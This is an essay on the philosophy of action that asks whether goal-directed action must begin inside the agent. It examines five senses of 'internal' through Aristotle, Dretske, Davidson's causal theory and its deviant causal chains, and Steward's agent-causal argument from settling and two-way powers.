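# Does goal-directed action have to begin inside the agent?

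## What it means for an action to begin inside the agent

In the philosophy of action, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers use the idea to separate what a person does from what merely happens to her. One way of drawing the line, which goes back to Aristotle, is to count a movement as the agent's own doing if it originates inside the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers widely agree that agency involves the initiation of action by the agent, but disagree about what such initiation consists of. Part of the difficulty is that writers use "inside" for quite different conditions.

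It can be hard to say whether an action began inside the agent. When a gust of wind blows a man through an open doorway, his movement begins outside him, and he has not acted. When a woman reading in an armchair gets up without being prompted by a noise, call or clock, she acts, and her movement seems to begin inside her. She has a goal if she gets up to fetch something, but she may only feel like standing. A sprinter who drives out of her blocks when the starting gun fires is also plainly acting, and her goal is the finish line. It is harder to say where her movement began, because her own legs pushed her forward but she would not have left the blocks without the gun.

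### Movement, goal-directed behaviour and action

Movement is the broadest of the terms and covers any change in the position of a body or body part, whatever causes it. Action is narrower, and the usual way to ask how much narrower is with a question of Wittgenstein's. Whenever I raise my arm, it goes up, so what more is there to my raising it than its going up? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* takes this as the classic formulation.

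An earlier edition of the encyclopedia's *Action* sorts behaviour into levels. The lowest level includes coughs, sneezes, blinks and the thrashing of a seizure, which a person "does" only in a thin sense, since she is normally passive. The next level is goal-directed behaviour, which is organised in a way that serves to bring about an end. Examples are a spider crossing a table and a person's fingers idly working a sweet wrapper loose while she thinks about something else. Intentional action is a narrower category, covering what an agent does with an intention or for a reason. The highest level is autonomous action, the self-aware conduct of a person who endorses her own motives.

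On the usual view, intentional actions are a subset of goal-directed behaviour, which is a subset of what organisms do. Intentional actions need not involve movement, since a sentry can stand still on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how much of this behaviour counts as action. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Someone who switches on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar has still acted in alerting him, because the same event was intentional as a switching-on of the light. Nothing the spider does is intentional under any description, so on this conception it does not act. Many philosophers find that too strict. In the summary of her book *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) observes that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about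 simpler kinds of agency.

A goal-directed movement may get its direction from outside the thing that moves. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) hold that goal-directedness arises from fields external to the thing they direct, and that agency is a matter of internal control. They concede that these claims look contradictory, and respond by distinguishing goal-directedness from self-directedness. If they are right, something can move toward a goal without being the source of its own direction.

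### Five readings of "internal"

When someone says that an action must have an internal origin, the claim can mean any of the following.

1. The motive force is in the body: the energy that drives the movement comes from the agent's own muscles or metabolism.
2. The last event before the movement is in the body.
3. That event is a mental state, such as an intention, or the bodily effect of one.
4. The agent as a whole is the source, and not merely some part or state of the agent.
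5. No external cue set the movement off, an external cue being an event outside the agent to which the movement responds.

The first two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a man strains forward against a rope and lurches when somebody cuts it. The force is all his own, but the last event before the lurch, the cut, happened outside his body. When a climber hanging from a branch opens her hand and falls, the last event before the fall is in her body, but gravity supplies the force.

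The second reading is a weaker form, and the third a stronger form, of the inner-causation requirement, the claim that a movement is an action, or is goal-directed, only if a state or event inside the agent causes it. Donald Davidson's causal theory is an example of the third reading. On this theory, the belief and desire that make up an agent's reason also cause the movement. Because a muscle contraction always comes between an intention and a moving leg, the third reading must require a mental state early enough in the causal chain to explain the contraction.

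The fourth reading starts from a worry about the third. If a state in me causes my arm to rise, it is unclear why this counts as my raising it rather than as something in me moving me. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, asks how movements that come from a part of the agent count as movements by the whole agent. Sometimes the answer is easy. When one football player throws the ball and another catches it and runs in to score, the team has scored, because the rules of the game and the players' positions make their actions the team's. McAdam thinks the parts of a living thing have comparable roles. Other philosophers think the agent must itself be a cause, in addition to its states.

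The fifth reading is the spontaneity requirement, which the sprinter fails because the gun set her off. She clearly passes the first three. Her muscles supply the force, the last events before her feet leave the blocks are nerve signals and contractions in her own body, and those events result from mental states, namely her intention to go at the gun and her hearing it. On most views she also passes the fourth, since most people would say that she, as a whole person, started to run.

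| Case | 1. Force in the body | 2. Last event in the body | 3. Mental state | 4. Whole agent the source | 5. No external cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the gust | no | no | no | no | no |
| Sneeze at pepper | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Sprinter at the gun | yes | yes | yes | on most views | no |
| Woman leaving her chair | yes | yes | yes | on most views | yes |

The table includes the sneeze because it satisfies the first two readings, yet hardly anyone would call it an action in the full sense. An origin in the body is therefore not enough for full action without a further condition on the kind of origin. The sprinter's case also gives some reason to think the fifth reading requires too much, since few people would say that she did not act.

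### Triggers, and what lies behind them

A trigger is a discrete event after which a movement begins. The trigger for the sprinter's start was the shot, which came from outside her, but the motive force was the energy already in her legs.

The philosopher Fred Dretske holds that an outside event can trigger an animal's behaviour, provided that it works through something inside the animal. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain his theory with a rat that has learnt to press a lever for food when a light comes on. For Dretske, behaviour is a process in which some internal state causes a movement. If an experimenter moves the rat's paw, the salient causes are external, so the movement is not part of the rat's behaviour. When the rat presses the lever itself, the movement is part of its behaviour, even though the light triggered it by causing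 a perceptual state in the rat, which then moved the paw. Dretske therefore requires behaviour to have an inner cause, but does not require it to arise spontaneously.

Dretske separates this triggering cause from a structuring cause, which explains why the inner state leads to that movement and not another. For the rat, the structuring cause is its history of reward, in which pressing brought food only when the light was on. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives a more everyday example. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the cursor follows the mouse because of the hardware and programming.

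Given this distinction, one could say that a cued action still begins inside the agent as long as the structure is inside, even if the trigger is outside. The sprinter's readiness to go at the gun is certainly in her. The rat's structure is also in the rat now, but much of what put it there was outside, since an experimenter arranged the rewards. Anyone who requires the agent to be the ultimate source of its structure as well as its movement is asking for much more than Dretske does.

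Initiation also differs from guidance. Initiation is whatever starts a movement, and guidance is the agent's steering of it while it happens, including a readiness to correct it. A thrown stone has an initiator but no guide once it has left the hand. When a friend shoves a skier down a slope, the skier guides the descent without having initiated it. Harry Frankfurt argued that guidance is what makes a movement an action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* cite Kieran Setiya for the view that guidance without initiation can be enough for intentional agency. According to the same notes, it is unclear whether all agency involves initiation, though nobody denies that it often does. The causal theory has also moved some way toward guidance. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, its early versions, in which beliefs and desires were the causes, largely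 gave way to accounts in which intentions guide and control an action as well as initiate it.

### Aristotle's test

The classical source for the idea that action begins inside the agent is Aristotle's discussion of praise and blame in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He calls an act compulsory when its moving principle is outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a man is carried somewhere by the wind or by people who have him in their power. An act is voluntary when its moving principle is in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. An inner origin is therefore necessary for voluntary action but not sufficient. A man who accidentally fires a catapult while showing how it works has moved his own hand, but he did not know that he was firing it.

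Aristotle's hard cases are those in which circumstances leave a person little choice. Sailors in a storm throw their cargo overboard. Nobody throws goods away voluntarily in the abstract, he says, but any sensible man does it to save himself and his crew. He calls such actions mixed but nearer to the voluntary, because we have to judge an act at the moment someone does it. At that moment the principle that moves the sailor's limbs is in the sailor, who can throw or refrain. He treats a man's act the same way when a tyrant holds his parents and children and orders him to do something base. But he allows that some pressures overstrain human nature, and he recommends pardon for acts done under them.

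A storm and a tyrant's order are both forceful external cues, but Aristotle counts responses to them as more voluntary than not, so his test cannot be the fifth reading. He also considers someone who claims that pleasant and noble objects compel us from without. He replies that every act would then be compulsory, since everyone does everything for the sake of such objects, and that it is absurd to take credit for one's noble acts while blaming pleasant objects for one's base ones. An opponent could accept that every act is compulsory, so the reply is not a proof, but it does show a difficulty for the spontaneity requirement. Almost anything a person does responds to something around her, so a defender has to explain why responding to a starting gun disqualifies a movement when responding to the sight of an apple does not.

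It is harder to say which of the other readings Aristotle had in mind. He speaks of a principle that moves the parts of the body, which suggests that something inside the agent moves them. McAdam traces the thesis behind modern causal theories, that "self-movement is internally caused bodily movement", to this book of the *Ethics*. But Aristotle also says that man himself is a moving principle of actions, which sounds like the fourth reading.

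### From the minimal agent to the intentional agent

Biologists and philosophers of biology apply the word "agent" far more widely than Aristotle applied "voluntary". The philosopher Samir Okasha sorts their usage into four concepts. The minimal concept requires only that an entity do something rather than have something happen to it. Okasha follows Dretske in distinguishing the two by whether the proximate cause of the movement is internal or external. Strictly, this is the second reading, although paraphrases sometimes describe it as requiring an internal motive force, which is the first. On either reading, dividing cells, beating hearts, swimming bacteria and swarming insect colonies are all minimal agents, as are many machines. A species is not, because extinction happens to it when its members die. An entity can depend on external conditions to do any of these things and still be a minimal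 agent.

The intentional agent is at the other end, and its behaviour results from its beliefs, desires and intentions. Okasha assumes everyone will agree that a bacterium swimming towards oxygen is not an intentional agent, since it has no belief about where the oxygen is. The intelligent agent and the rational agent fall in between. The intelligent agent, a concept from artificial intelligence, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. A thermostat is a simple example, and nearly every organism qualifies. The rational agent, a concept from economics, makes choices consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximising some quantity.

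An intelligent agent differs from a minimal one by responding to things outside it, which bears on the spontaneity requirement. Okasha's examples are a bird that migrates when the temperature drops, an insect that follows a pheromone trail and a plant that grows towards light. An external cue prompts or steers the behaviour in each case, so responding to cues is part of what makes an organism more than a minimal agent on this scale. Okasha thinks that autonomy is what makes organisms special among flexible, goal-directed systems, and that none of the four concepts captures it. Someone who insists that action must begin inside the agent may well have autonomy in mind, but would need a further argument to show that autonomy excludes cues.

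### Two meanings of "spontaneous"

In everyday talk, a spontaneous action is one done at once, without planning. Leferman (2025), in *What makes an intentional action spontaneous?*, contrasts a passerby who rushes over to someone who is collapsing with a person carrying out a long-held plan. Leferman proposes that the spontaneous agent goes directly from a reason to the action, with no practical reasoning in between. Aristotle counted these spur-of-the-moment acts as voluntary but not chosen, because choice involves deliberation.

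The passerby fails the spontaneity requirement because the collapse set her running. A woman who has planned for a year to resign, and hands in her letter one morning without any outside prompt, meets the requirement, though nobody would call her spontaneous. The everyday word describes how a person gets from a reason to an action, while the requirement is about where the trigger lies, so an action can fit either one without the other.

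Some philosophers of agency use "spontaneous" in a third sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that an agent's exercise of agency may be "entirely spontaneous", meaning that she may start an action for no reason and without any prior intention. This sense leaves open whether an outside cue, such as a starting gun or a green light, triggered the action. The woman in the armchair might be spontaneous in all three senses, but the sprinter is spontaneous in none of them, since she has trained for months to start running when she hears the gun.

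## The view that action needs an inner mental cause

According to the causal theory of action, a movement is an intentional action when the agent's mental states cause it and make sense of it from her point of view. The theory is the best-known version of the inner-causation requirement, but it was unpopular until the early 1960s. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many philosophers then believed a person's reasons for acting could not cause anything. Donald Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) did most to change their minds, and philosophers now often treat the causal view as obvious.

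### The argument from "because"

Davidson holds that a reason explains an action only if the agent favours actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. He calls the favouring a pro attitude, a deliberately loose term that covers desires, urges, moral views and passing whims. The pro attitude and the belief together make up the agent's primary reason. Davidson also claims that the primary reason causes the action. Without that claim, his account could be a theory of how reasons justify actions.

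Suppose a woman drives to a hospital to visit her aunt. She loves her aunt and believes a visit will cheer her up. She also wants to inherit her aunt's house and believes a visit will improve her chances. Each attitude, paired with its belief, gives her a reason to go and makes the drive look sensible. Now suppose she went out of love, and the house played no part, though it had crossed her mind. On Davidson's view, this is true because her love and the belief that went with it caused her to go, and her interest in the house did not. Having a reason that made sense of the visit can't account for the difference, because she had two such reasons and each made equal sense of it.

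Somebody might try to draw the distinction without causes by asking what she would have done in other circumstances, but this test can mislead. If the aunt had already left the house to a charity, the woman would still have gone, which suggests that love was her reason. But perhaps if she had loved her aunt less, her greed would have taken over and she would have gone anyway, even though love moved her on the day.

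A. I. Melden, whom Davidson criticized, thought that we explain an action by redescribing it in its context. For example, we understand why a driver raises his arm once we see that he is signalling a turn. Davidson agrees that reasons redescribe actions. But a driver who is approaching a turn, and who knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, might still raise his arm to wave to a friend. Other opponents argued that wanting to turn on a light can't cause turning it on, because the two are connected in meaning and a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but it still describes one event causing another.

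Davidson presents the causal view as the only available scheme that explains the "because", so his argument would lose much of its force if someone produced another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several non-causal theories, though most philosophers reject them. The fact that people can be wrong about why they acted gives some support to Davidson. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants seemed to give reasons that could not have been the ones they acted on. Some readers concluded that reasons do not cause actions, but Nisbett and Wilson rejected that conclusion. Such reports can be mistaken only if there is a fact about which reason the person acted on, and on Davidson's account it is the reason that caused the action.

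An attitude that lasts for years cannot by itself explain why someone acts at a particular moment. Davidson therefore looks for an event, such as the onset of a desire or the forming of a belief. A driver may have wanted to get home safely all along, but he signals when he notices his turn coming up. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, points out that only one mental event is needed, so the desire can be years old if the belief is new. So noticing something can cause an action, and much of what people notice is outside them.

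### Which intentions start a movement and which sustain it

In 1963 Davidson held that to intend something was to have a suitable desire and belief. Most philosophers of action now think that intentions are mental states in their own right. A person can want both to spend the evening at the cinema and to spend it at home, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Once she intends to go to the cinema, she stops weighing the options and starts looking up buses. Michael Bratman made this role of intentions in settling what to do central to his work on planning. On this version of the causal theory, an intention causes the action, and desires and beliefs come earlier in the causal chain.

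John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), distinguished prior intentions from intentions-in-action. A prior intention is one the agent forms before acting, such as a decision at breakfast to post a letter. An intention-in-action is the intention she has while she is posting it. The prior intention causes the intention-in-action, which starts her arm moving and sustains the movement for as long as it lasts. A man who suddenly hits someone may have had no prior intention, but for Searle he still had an intention-in-action.

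Elisabeth Pacherie (2008) divides the mental causes of action into distal, proximal and motor intentions. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to phone her brother on Friday. This is a distal intention, and it causes no movement on Monday. On Friday evening it leads to a proximal intention to ring him now, on the phone in front of her. The proximal intention starts the action and guides it in ways she can attend to, so she redials if she gets a wrong number. Motor intentions specify the details of her movements, such as how far to reach and how wide to open her hand. They are the most immediate mental causes of each movement, and they guide it with fast corrections that she is mostly unaware of.

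Any theory of this kind has to say whether the intention that starts a movement also sustains it. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* raises this question against the philosopher John Bishop. If there is one intention, it has to persist through the movement, and if there are several, they have to work together and respond to feedback. Searle's intention-in-action persists, while Pacherie has several intentions working together. Davidson's argument from "because" does not establish how far the cause initiates the action and how far it guides it. The woman's love for her aunt could explain her drive to the hospital by starting it, by keeping her on the road there, or both.

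### How an outside event can trigger an inner cause

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that behaviour is a process in which an inner state, C, causes a movement, M. The movement is only the last part of that process. When a rat sees a light and presses a lever, C is seeing the light and M is the paw going down. The light causes C, but the behaviour still begins with C.

Dretske needs structuring causes as well because the trigger does not explain why C leads to M. When a starting gun fires, a sprinter runs, her coach starts a stopwatch and a child in the stands covers his ears. The shot triggers all three responses, so it cannot explain by itself why the sprinter runs. A full explanation has to mention her training and her intention to go at the gun. Structuring causes also give Dretske a place for reasons. He argues in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*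 that facts about what a state represents can be structuring causes even though biological events trigger the behaviour. The rat's rewards made C a cause of pressing because C indicated that the light was on, so what C indicates helps to explain why C causes pressing.

An external stimulus of this sort can cause an action without ruling out the agent's part in it. The gun does make the sprinter run, but only because she hears it and is ready to run in a way that the child in the stands is not.

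Dretske's definition of behaviour is broad enough to include the knee-jerk reflex, in which a tap below the knee causes nerve signals that make the leg kick. To account for action for a reason, he must also show that C's content explains its effect, and critics doubt that he has. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), the common objection was that he explains why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but not how content matters on each occasion. The woman's upbringing may explain why love for her relatives generally leads her to visit them, but Davidson's question was why she went this time. The paper argues that Dretske could extend his account to meet the objection. Even if he could not, his point about external triggers would stand, because it requires only an inner state between the stimulus and the movement.

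### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself described the case that has caused the most trouble for the theory. In his 1973 example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. They gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused him to loosen it, yet he did not do so intentionally.

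Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the right mental state causes the right movement in the wrong way. It shows that an inner mental cause is not sufficient for intentional action. The climber's slip even meets the spontaneity requirement, which the sprinter's start fails, since no shout or gust of wind set off his hands. Yet the sprinter acts and the climber does not, and this cannot be because her movement began further inside her than his did.

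A causal chain can also go wrong later on. A nephew sets off to murder his uncle, and on the way he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He was driving intentionally, but the killing was an accident. Philosophers usually call the climber's case basic deviance and the nephew's consequential deviance. Basic deviance matters more to the question of where action begins, because the climber does not act at all when he loses his grip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson was pessimistic about finding a general account of the right causal route and suggested that the theory gives only necessary conditions. Alvin Goldman thought the question belonged to science, but most later causalists have tried to answer it themselves.

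### Attempts to specify the right route

One repair requires the intention to cause the movement proximately, with nothing of the wrong sort in between. Myles Brand defended a version of this. The climber's nervousness comes between his intention and his slip, so the slip does not meet the requirement. But muscle contractions come between intention and movement even in ordinary actions, so the requirement can apply only to the first stage of the causal chain. Removing the nervousness is not enough either, because if the intention directly set off a spasm in the climber's motor nerves, he still would not have let go intentionally.

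Christopher Peacocke's 1979 proposal is more promising. He requires the movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention. Roughly, what the agent's body does must be a lawlike function of what she intends, so that a slightly different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. A climber in control of his hands pays out about a foot of rope when he means to pay out one foot, and about two when he means two. The nervous climber's hands would have opened in much the same way whatever the details of his plan. Markus Schlosser similarly proposes that a mental state must cause the movement in virtue of that state's content. Nervousness has no such content, so on his view the climber's reason does not cause the slip in the required way.

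Peacocke also supplied a hard case for his own condition. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and then stimulates the nerves to her muscles, so that her arm moves just as she intended. The movement is sensitive to her intention, because if she had intended a different one, the neurophysiologist would have produced that instead. Peacocke denies that the movement is her intentional action, because an agent must originate her own actions. He therefore requires that the causal chain not run through another person's intentions. Bishop answers with a case in which an assistant merely holds the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The assistant holds them intentionally, so this chain also runs through another person's intentions, yet it is hard to deny that the patient moves her own arm.

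Bishop thinks the difference lies in the feedback. In most actions, information about the limb flows back to the agent, who uses it to adjust the movement. With the assistant, this information reaches the patient's brain, whereas in Peacocke's case it reaches the neurophysiologist, if it reaches anyone. Bishop therefore requires that any feedback return to the agent. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the information on to the patient, and the case would then meet Bishop's condition but still be deviant. However, it may not be deviant. If the patient could feel where her arm was, and change its course at any moment by changing her intention, the neurophysiologist would function much like a nerve. The paper's other example is harder to answer. Mirrors and fake images give the patient feedback that does not come from her arm, and the arm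 does what she intends only by luck. To exclude this case, Bishop would have to require that the feedback come from the movement itself.

Many causalists now say that the intention must sustain and guide the movement as well as set it off. This excludes the climber's case, because his intention does not guide his hands as they slip. Di Nucci thinks this repair misses the lesson of the deviant cases, which all depend on a lack of control. If control is a further requirement, he argues, then a movement's causal history cannot settle whether it is an action. A causalist can answer that control is itself causal, since the intention goes on causing and adjusting the movement while it lasts. This is a good answer, but a causalist who gives it must abandon the idea that what happened before a movement is enough to make it an action, an idea Harry Frankfurt also criticized.

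Alfred Mele and Paul Moser (1994) extend the idea of guidance to consequential deviance by requiring the agent to follow a plan. In a stock example, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The killing did not go to plan, so it was not intentional. Di Nucci objects that one can always build a new deviant case around a more detailed plan. He imagines a killer whose bullet follows exactly the path he intended, but only because an invisible superhero grabs it halfway and guides it to the victim. This example weakens their account less than it seems to because, as Di Nucci reports their analysis, Mele and Moser also require the agent to have suitably reliable control over whether he succeeds, which this killer seems to lack.

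### Habits, impulses and absent-minded acts

Deviant causal chains leave open whether intentional action needs an inner mental cause. The challenge to that requirement comes from things people do without seeming to have a reason in mind.

Impulsive acts are the easiest for a causalist to handle, because Davidson's pro attitudes include sudden urges. When someone says she did something "for no reason", Davidson takes her to mean that she had no reason beyond wanting to do it. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, mentions a person who scratches out the eyes in a photograph of a rival, and another who whistles while working. Both seem to act purposefully without a purpose in mind. The causalist can say that the first person wanted to scratch out the eyes and believed she was doing so. This is probably true but explains very little, and it is less clear that the whistler has even a comparable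 desire and belief.

Habits raise a different problem because people often act on them without thinking. An experienced driver changes gear this way, and on a Saturday she may absent-mindedly take the road to her office when she meant to go to the shops. Causalists reply that their theory never required conscious deliberation. For the same reason, Benjamin Libet's experiment on the timing of conscious urges to move does not directly threaten the theory. Causalists add that an intention can automatically trigger learned movements, and that most skilled activity serves some larger aim. On this view, the gear change is intentional because it serves the driver's intention to drive somewhere. The wrong turning is harder to explain because it goes against her plan, but a causalist can say that she turned the wheel intentionally and drove towards the office unintentionally.

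Davidson considered a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. He held that the cook need not be aware of the relevant attitudes, as long as he would have reasoned from them to the action had he been aware of them. Taken alone, this condition is hard to reconcile with Davidson's 1963 argument. The woman who visited her aunt could also have reasoned from her hopes for the house, but those hopes were not why she went. The causalist still has to show that the cook's attitudes were influencing him at the time, which does not follow from his being able to cite them.

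The details of ordinary actions raise a similar difficulty. Torbjörn Tännsjö points out that when someone kicks a ball, many of her leg's movements are not responses to the content of her wish to kick it. The causalist can say that she kicked the ball intentionally without intentionally lifting her leg by twelve centimetres. Di Nucci replies that she would probably agree, if asked, that she had somehow meant to lift it that far too. Pacherie's motor intentions could be the inner cause of these movements, since they deal with distances and angles. But nobody could cite a motor intention as her reason for acting, so motor intentions differ from the reasons Davidson started with.

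Doing nothing on purpose is another difficult case for this view. Carolina Sartorio argues that when someone intentionally fails to act, the cause is the absence of an intention to act. If she is right, a sentry may stand still on purpose without an inner mental cause. Randolph Clarke replies that such a person usually has an intention not to move, which plays an important causal role.

Causalists have fairly good answers when an act serves a larger intention. Idle whistling and absent-mindedly unwrapping a sweet are harder to explain. A causalist can save the theory by denying that these are intentional actions, but this narrows the theory and leaves open whether goal-directed movement in general needs a mental cause.

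### What the theory needs to be inside

On the causal theory, a mental state with suitable content must cause the movement, by a route that leaves the agent in control. This is the third of the five readings of "internal", plus a condition on the route. The force that produces the movement and the last event before it can both be outside the body. For example, when a paralysed woman moves a robotic arm through an implant in her brain, an electric motor supplies the force and the last event before the arm moves is in the machine, but a causalist has no reason to deny that she moves the arm intentionally.

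Causalists think their view already accounts for how the agent as a whole can be the source of an action. They hold that an agent's initiating an action is nothing more than her own mental states causing it in the right way. Their opponents think this account leaves out the agent.

The theory allows actions to have external cues, because the intention or belief that causes a movement can itself be the effect of something outside the agent. Davidson's driver, for example, signals because he notices his turn. O'Brien asks for more independence than this. She suggests that an intentional agent must be able to suppress her desires in a way that her immediate surroundings do not determine. But an agent can have this ability without starting each movement unprompted. In O'Brien's example, a hungry child reaches for an apple because she sees it, and stops when a friend frowns because she thinks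 it would be wrong to take it.

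## The view that the agent itself must be the source

Some philosophers object that, on the causal theory, an agent's mental states produce her action and she herself does nothing. They hold that the source of an action is the whole agent, which is the fourth of the five readings of "internal".

This view has two main versions. One comes from the debate about free will. Its defenders think an agent has a power to act or not to act, and that nothing earlier forces her to use it in a particular way. The other comes from theoretical biology and cognitive science. Its defenders think the source is an organised system, usually a living one, that keeps itself going and regulates its exchanges with its surroundings.

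### Agents as causes

According to agent-causal theories, an agent can cause something in a way that does not reduce to events inside her causing it. Roderick Chisholm, who revived the idea in the 1960s, compared each of us to an unmoved prime mover. C. D. Broad had already objected that such a cause cannot explain why its effect happens when it does. A woman exists before, during and after she stands up, so her existence does not explain why she stood up at noon rather than at five past. Her noticing the time might explain it, but that is an event. An agent-causal theorist can reply that noticing the time gave her an occasion to stand, but that she still caused the action herself.

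Helen Steward defends a version that makes such causes less mysterious. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (2012), she denies that agents cause their actions. If they did, we could ask how, and the answer "by acting" would start a regress. On her view, an action is an agent's causing of something else, starting with a movement of the agent's body. Clarke points out in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that she also counts stones and masses of water as causes, so on her view agents are not unusual in being things that cause.

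Steward also doubts that causal theorists can do without the agent. They analyse an action as a bodily movement with mental causes, but only some moving things have bodies in the relevant sense. We wouldn't call the turning of a clock's hands a bodily movement, for example. Steward thinks that seeing something as having a body already means seeing it as an agent in control of that body.

In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* (2014), Steward makes a similar point about the neurophysiologist who moves a patient's arm as the patient intends. Bishop required feedback from the arm to reach the patient. Steward replies that the neurophysiologist could read the feedback off the patient's brain and make the corrections himself. The patient has to use the feedback, and this requirement mentions the agent again. Causalists may hope to explain "use" in terms of how the patient's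 brain works, but Steward is right that they still need to give that explanation.

### The argument from settling

Determinism is the thesis that the complete facts about any one time, together with the laws of nature, entail everything that happens afterwards. Many philosophers think it threatens moral responsibility, because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), argues that it threatens something more basic, namely action itself. Her argument, as Clarke reconstructs it, goes like this:

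1. When an agent acts, some matter is up to her at that time.
2. A matter is up to her at that time only if she settles it then.
3. She can settle a matter at a time only if nothing earlier has already settled it.
4. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature have already settled every matter.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody ever acts.

To settle a matter, in this sense, is to close a question that was open until then. Before a woman moves, it is open whether her arm will go up, and she closes the question by moving it. Steward applies the argument to decisions, to dancing and to absent-mindedly scratching one's head, and also to cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms.

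On Steward's account, an agent need not have been able to avoid everything she does. There need only be some description of what she did under which she could have not done it. This applies even to animals, whose instincts seem to leave them little choice. A bored cat that has just spotted a mouse in the grass perhaps cannot help stalking it, but she can take one route or another, go a little faster or slower, and stop more or less often to reassess. She could therefore have avoided "moving her paws in exactly this way".

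An addict who could have injected his other arm is no less to blame for injecting. Steward agrees that such small alternatives don't affect blame, but she thinks they matter because without them nobody would be acting.

When a cat stalks a mouse, the mouse prompts the stalking and, together with instinct, may even make it inevitable, but on Steward's view the cat still acts. Steward therefore does not impose the spontaneity requirement, and allows an outside event to set off an action as long as it does not fix every detail. According to Clarke, Steward holds that any activity must unfold indeterministically from start to finish, so the cat goes on settling where to put her paws until she pounces.

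### Two senses of "settle"

Clarke accepts that "settle" can mean what Steward needs it to mean. On his reading of that sense, an action settles whether something happens if, given the laws of nature, the action is enough to make the thing happen or to rule it out, and nothing earlier was enough for either. But he thinks the word also has an ordinary sense that is compatible with determinism.

Suppose someone wants to know whether Oswald acted alone in killing Kennedy. He reads about it, talks to experts and makes up his mind. In making up his mind, he settles whether he believes that Oswald acted alone. It does not seem to follow that nothing earlier determined his conclusion. If determinism is true, the distant past settled what he would believe in one sense, and he settled it later in another. The phrase "up to you" is just as flexible. When a graduate student asks whether she may arrange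 her studies in a certain way, and the handbook neither requires nor forbids it, Clarke can tell her it is up to her without taking a view on determinism.

If our concept of agency involves only this weaker sort of settling, the third step of the argument fails. Steward concedes that speaking of settling something "at a time" does not remove the ambiguity, and that she was too quick to treat the causal theory as her only rival. But she says the fourth chapter of her book argues for the stronger sense. She considers this an empirical question about how people think. Her evidence includes work in developmental psychology, and her article says people begin to treat animate things specially by the age of three months. She also cites experiments by Shaun Nichols which suggest that people credit agents, but not inanimate objects, with the power to do a thing or not. She has reservations about Nichols's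 work and does not claim that her argument is conclusive.

It is hard to infer from this evidence that people hold any view about determinism. A child who says that her brother could have taken the other biscuit may mean only that nobody stopped him, and that he would have taken it if he had wanted it. She need not think that the state of the universe a thousand years ago left his choice undetermined. Even if people do think of agents in Steward's way, they could be mistaken. Steward replies that we probably think this way because it is useful, and that it is probably useful because it is roughly true. This supports the claim that animals differ from stones, but compatibilists already accept that claim.

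Another worry is that physicists might one day discover that determinism is true, and Steward's view would then imply that nobody had ever done anything, which would be a very odd conclusion. Steward replies that determinism is a claim about all facts, including facts about revolutions and stock market crashes, and that whether the laws of physics dictate those is partly a question for metaphysics. Still, she allows that physicists could conceivably prove determinism, and says she would then have to withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. This is sensible, but it suggests she is surer that agents exist than that they need an open future. A compatibilist could reasonably ask why she shouldn't withdraw the claim now, without waiting for physicists to prove determinism.

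### Two-way powers and the spontaneity of the will

Salt has the power to dissolve, and it does so whenever it is put in water and nothing interferes. Philosophers call this a one-way power. An agent seems to have a different kind of power, because she can raise her arm or keep it down in the same circumstances. Steward describes agency as a two-way power, a single power to do something or not to do it.

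Kim Frost has questioned whether there can be a two-way power, such as a power either to raise one's arm or to keep it down. Philosophers usually tell powers apart by what they are powers to do. If a single description covers both options, such as "deciding the matter", then the agent has a one-way power to decide. If no single description covers both, she seems to have two one-way powers, much as water has a power to freeze and a power to boil. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, defends two-way powers and offers her own solution to this problem.

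Frost prefers a solution based on Aristotle, who also believed in two-way powers. A doctor's knowledge of medicine, for example, enables her to heal or to harm. For Frost, a distinctive form of reasoning unifies the two. This would be awkward for Steward, since spiders presumably do not reason about what to do. It would also weaken her case against determinism. Aristotle thought that desire or choice determines which way an agent uses such a power, and that the agent must then act accordingly, so someone could have a two-way power of this kind in a deterministic world.

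E. J. Lowe, in *Personal Agency* (2008), locates the two-way power in the will. He holds that a person moves her arm by willing it to move, and that her willing causes the movement but nothing causes the willing. He calls the will a spontaneous power, like a radium atom's power to decay, which needs no trigger. Lowe's condition is in one way stronger than the spontaneity requirement, because it excludes inner as well as outer causes of the willing. A starting gun may give a sprinter a reason to push off, but in Lowe's view neither the shot nor her hearing it can cause her to will the movement.

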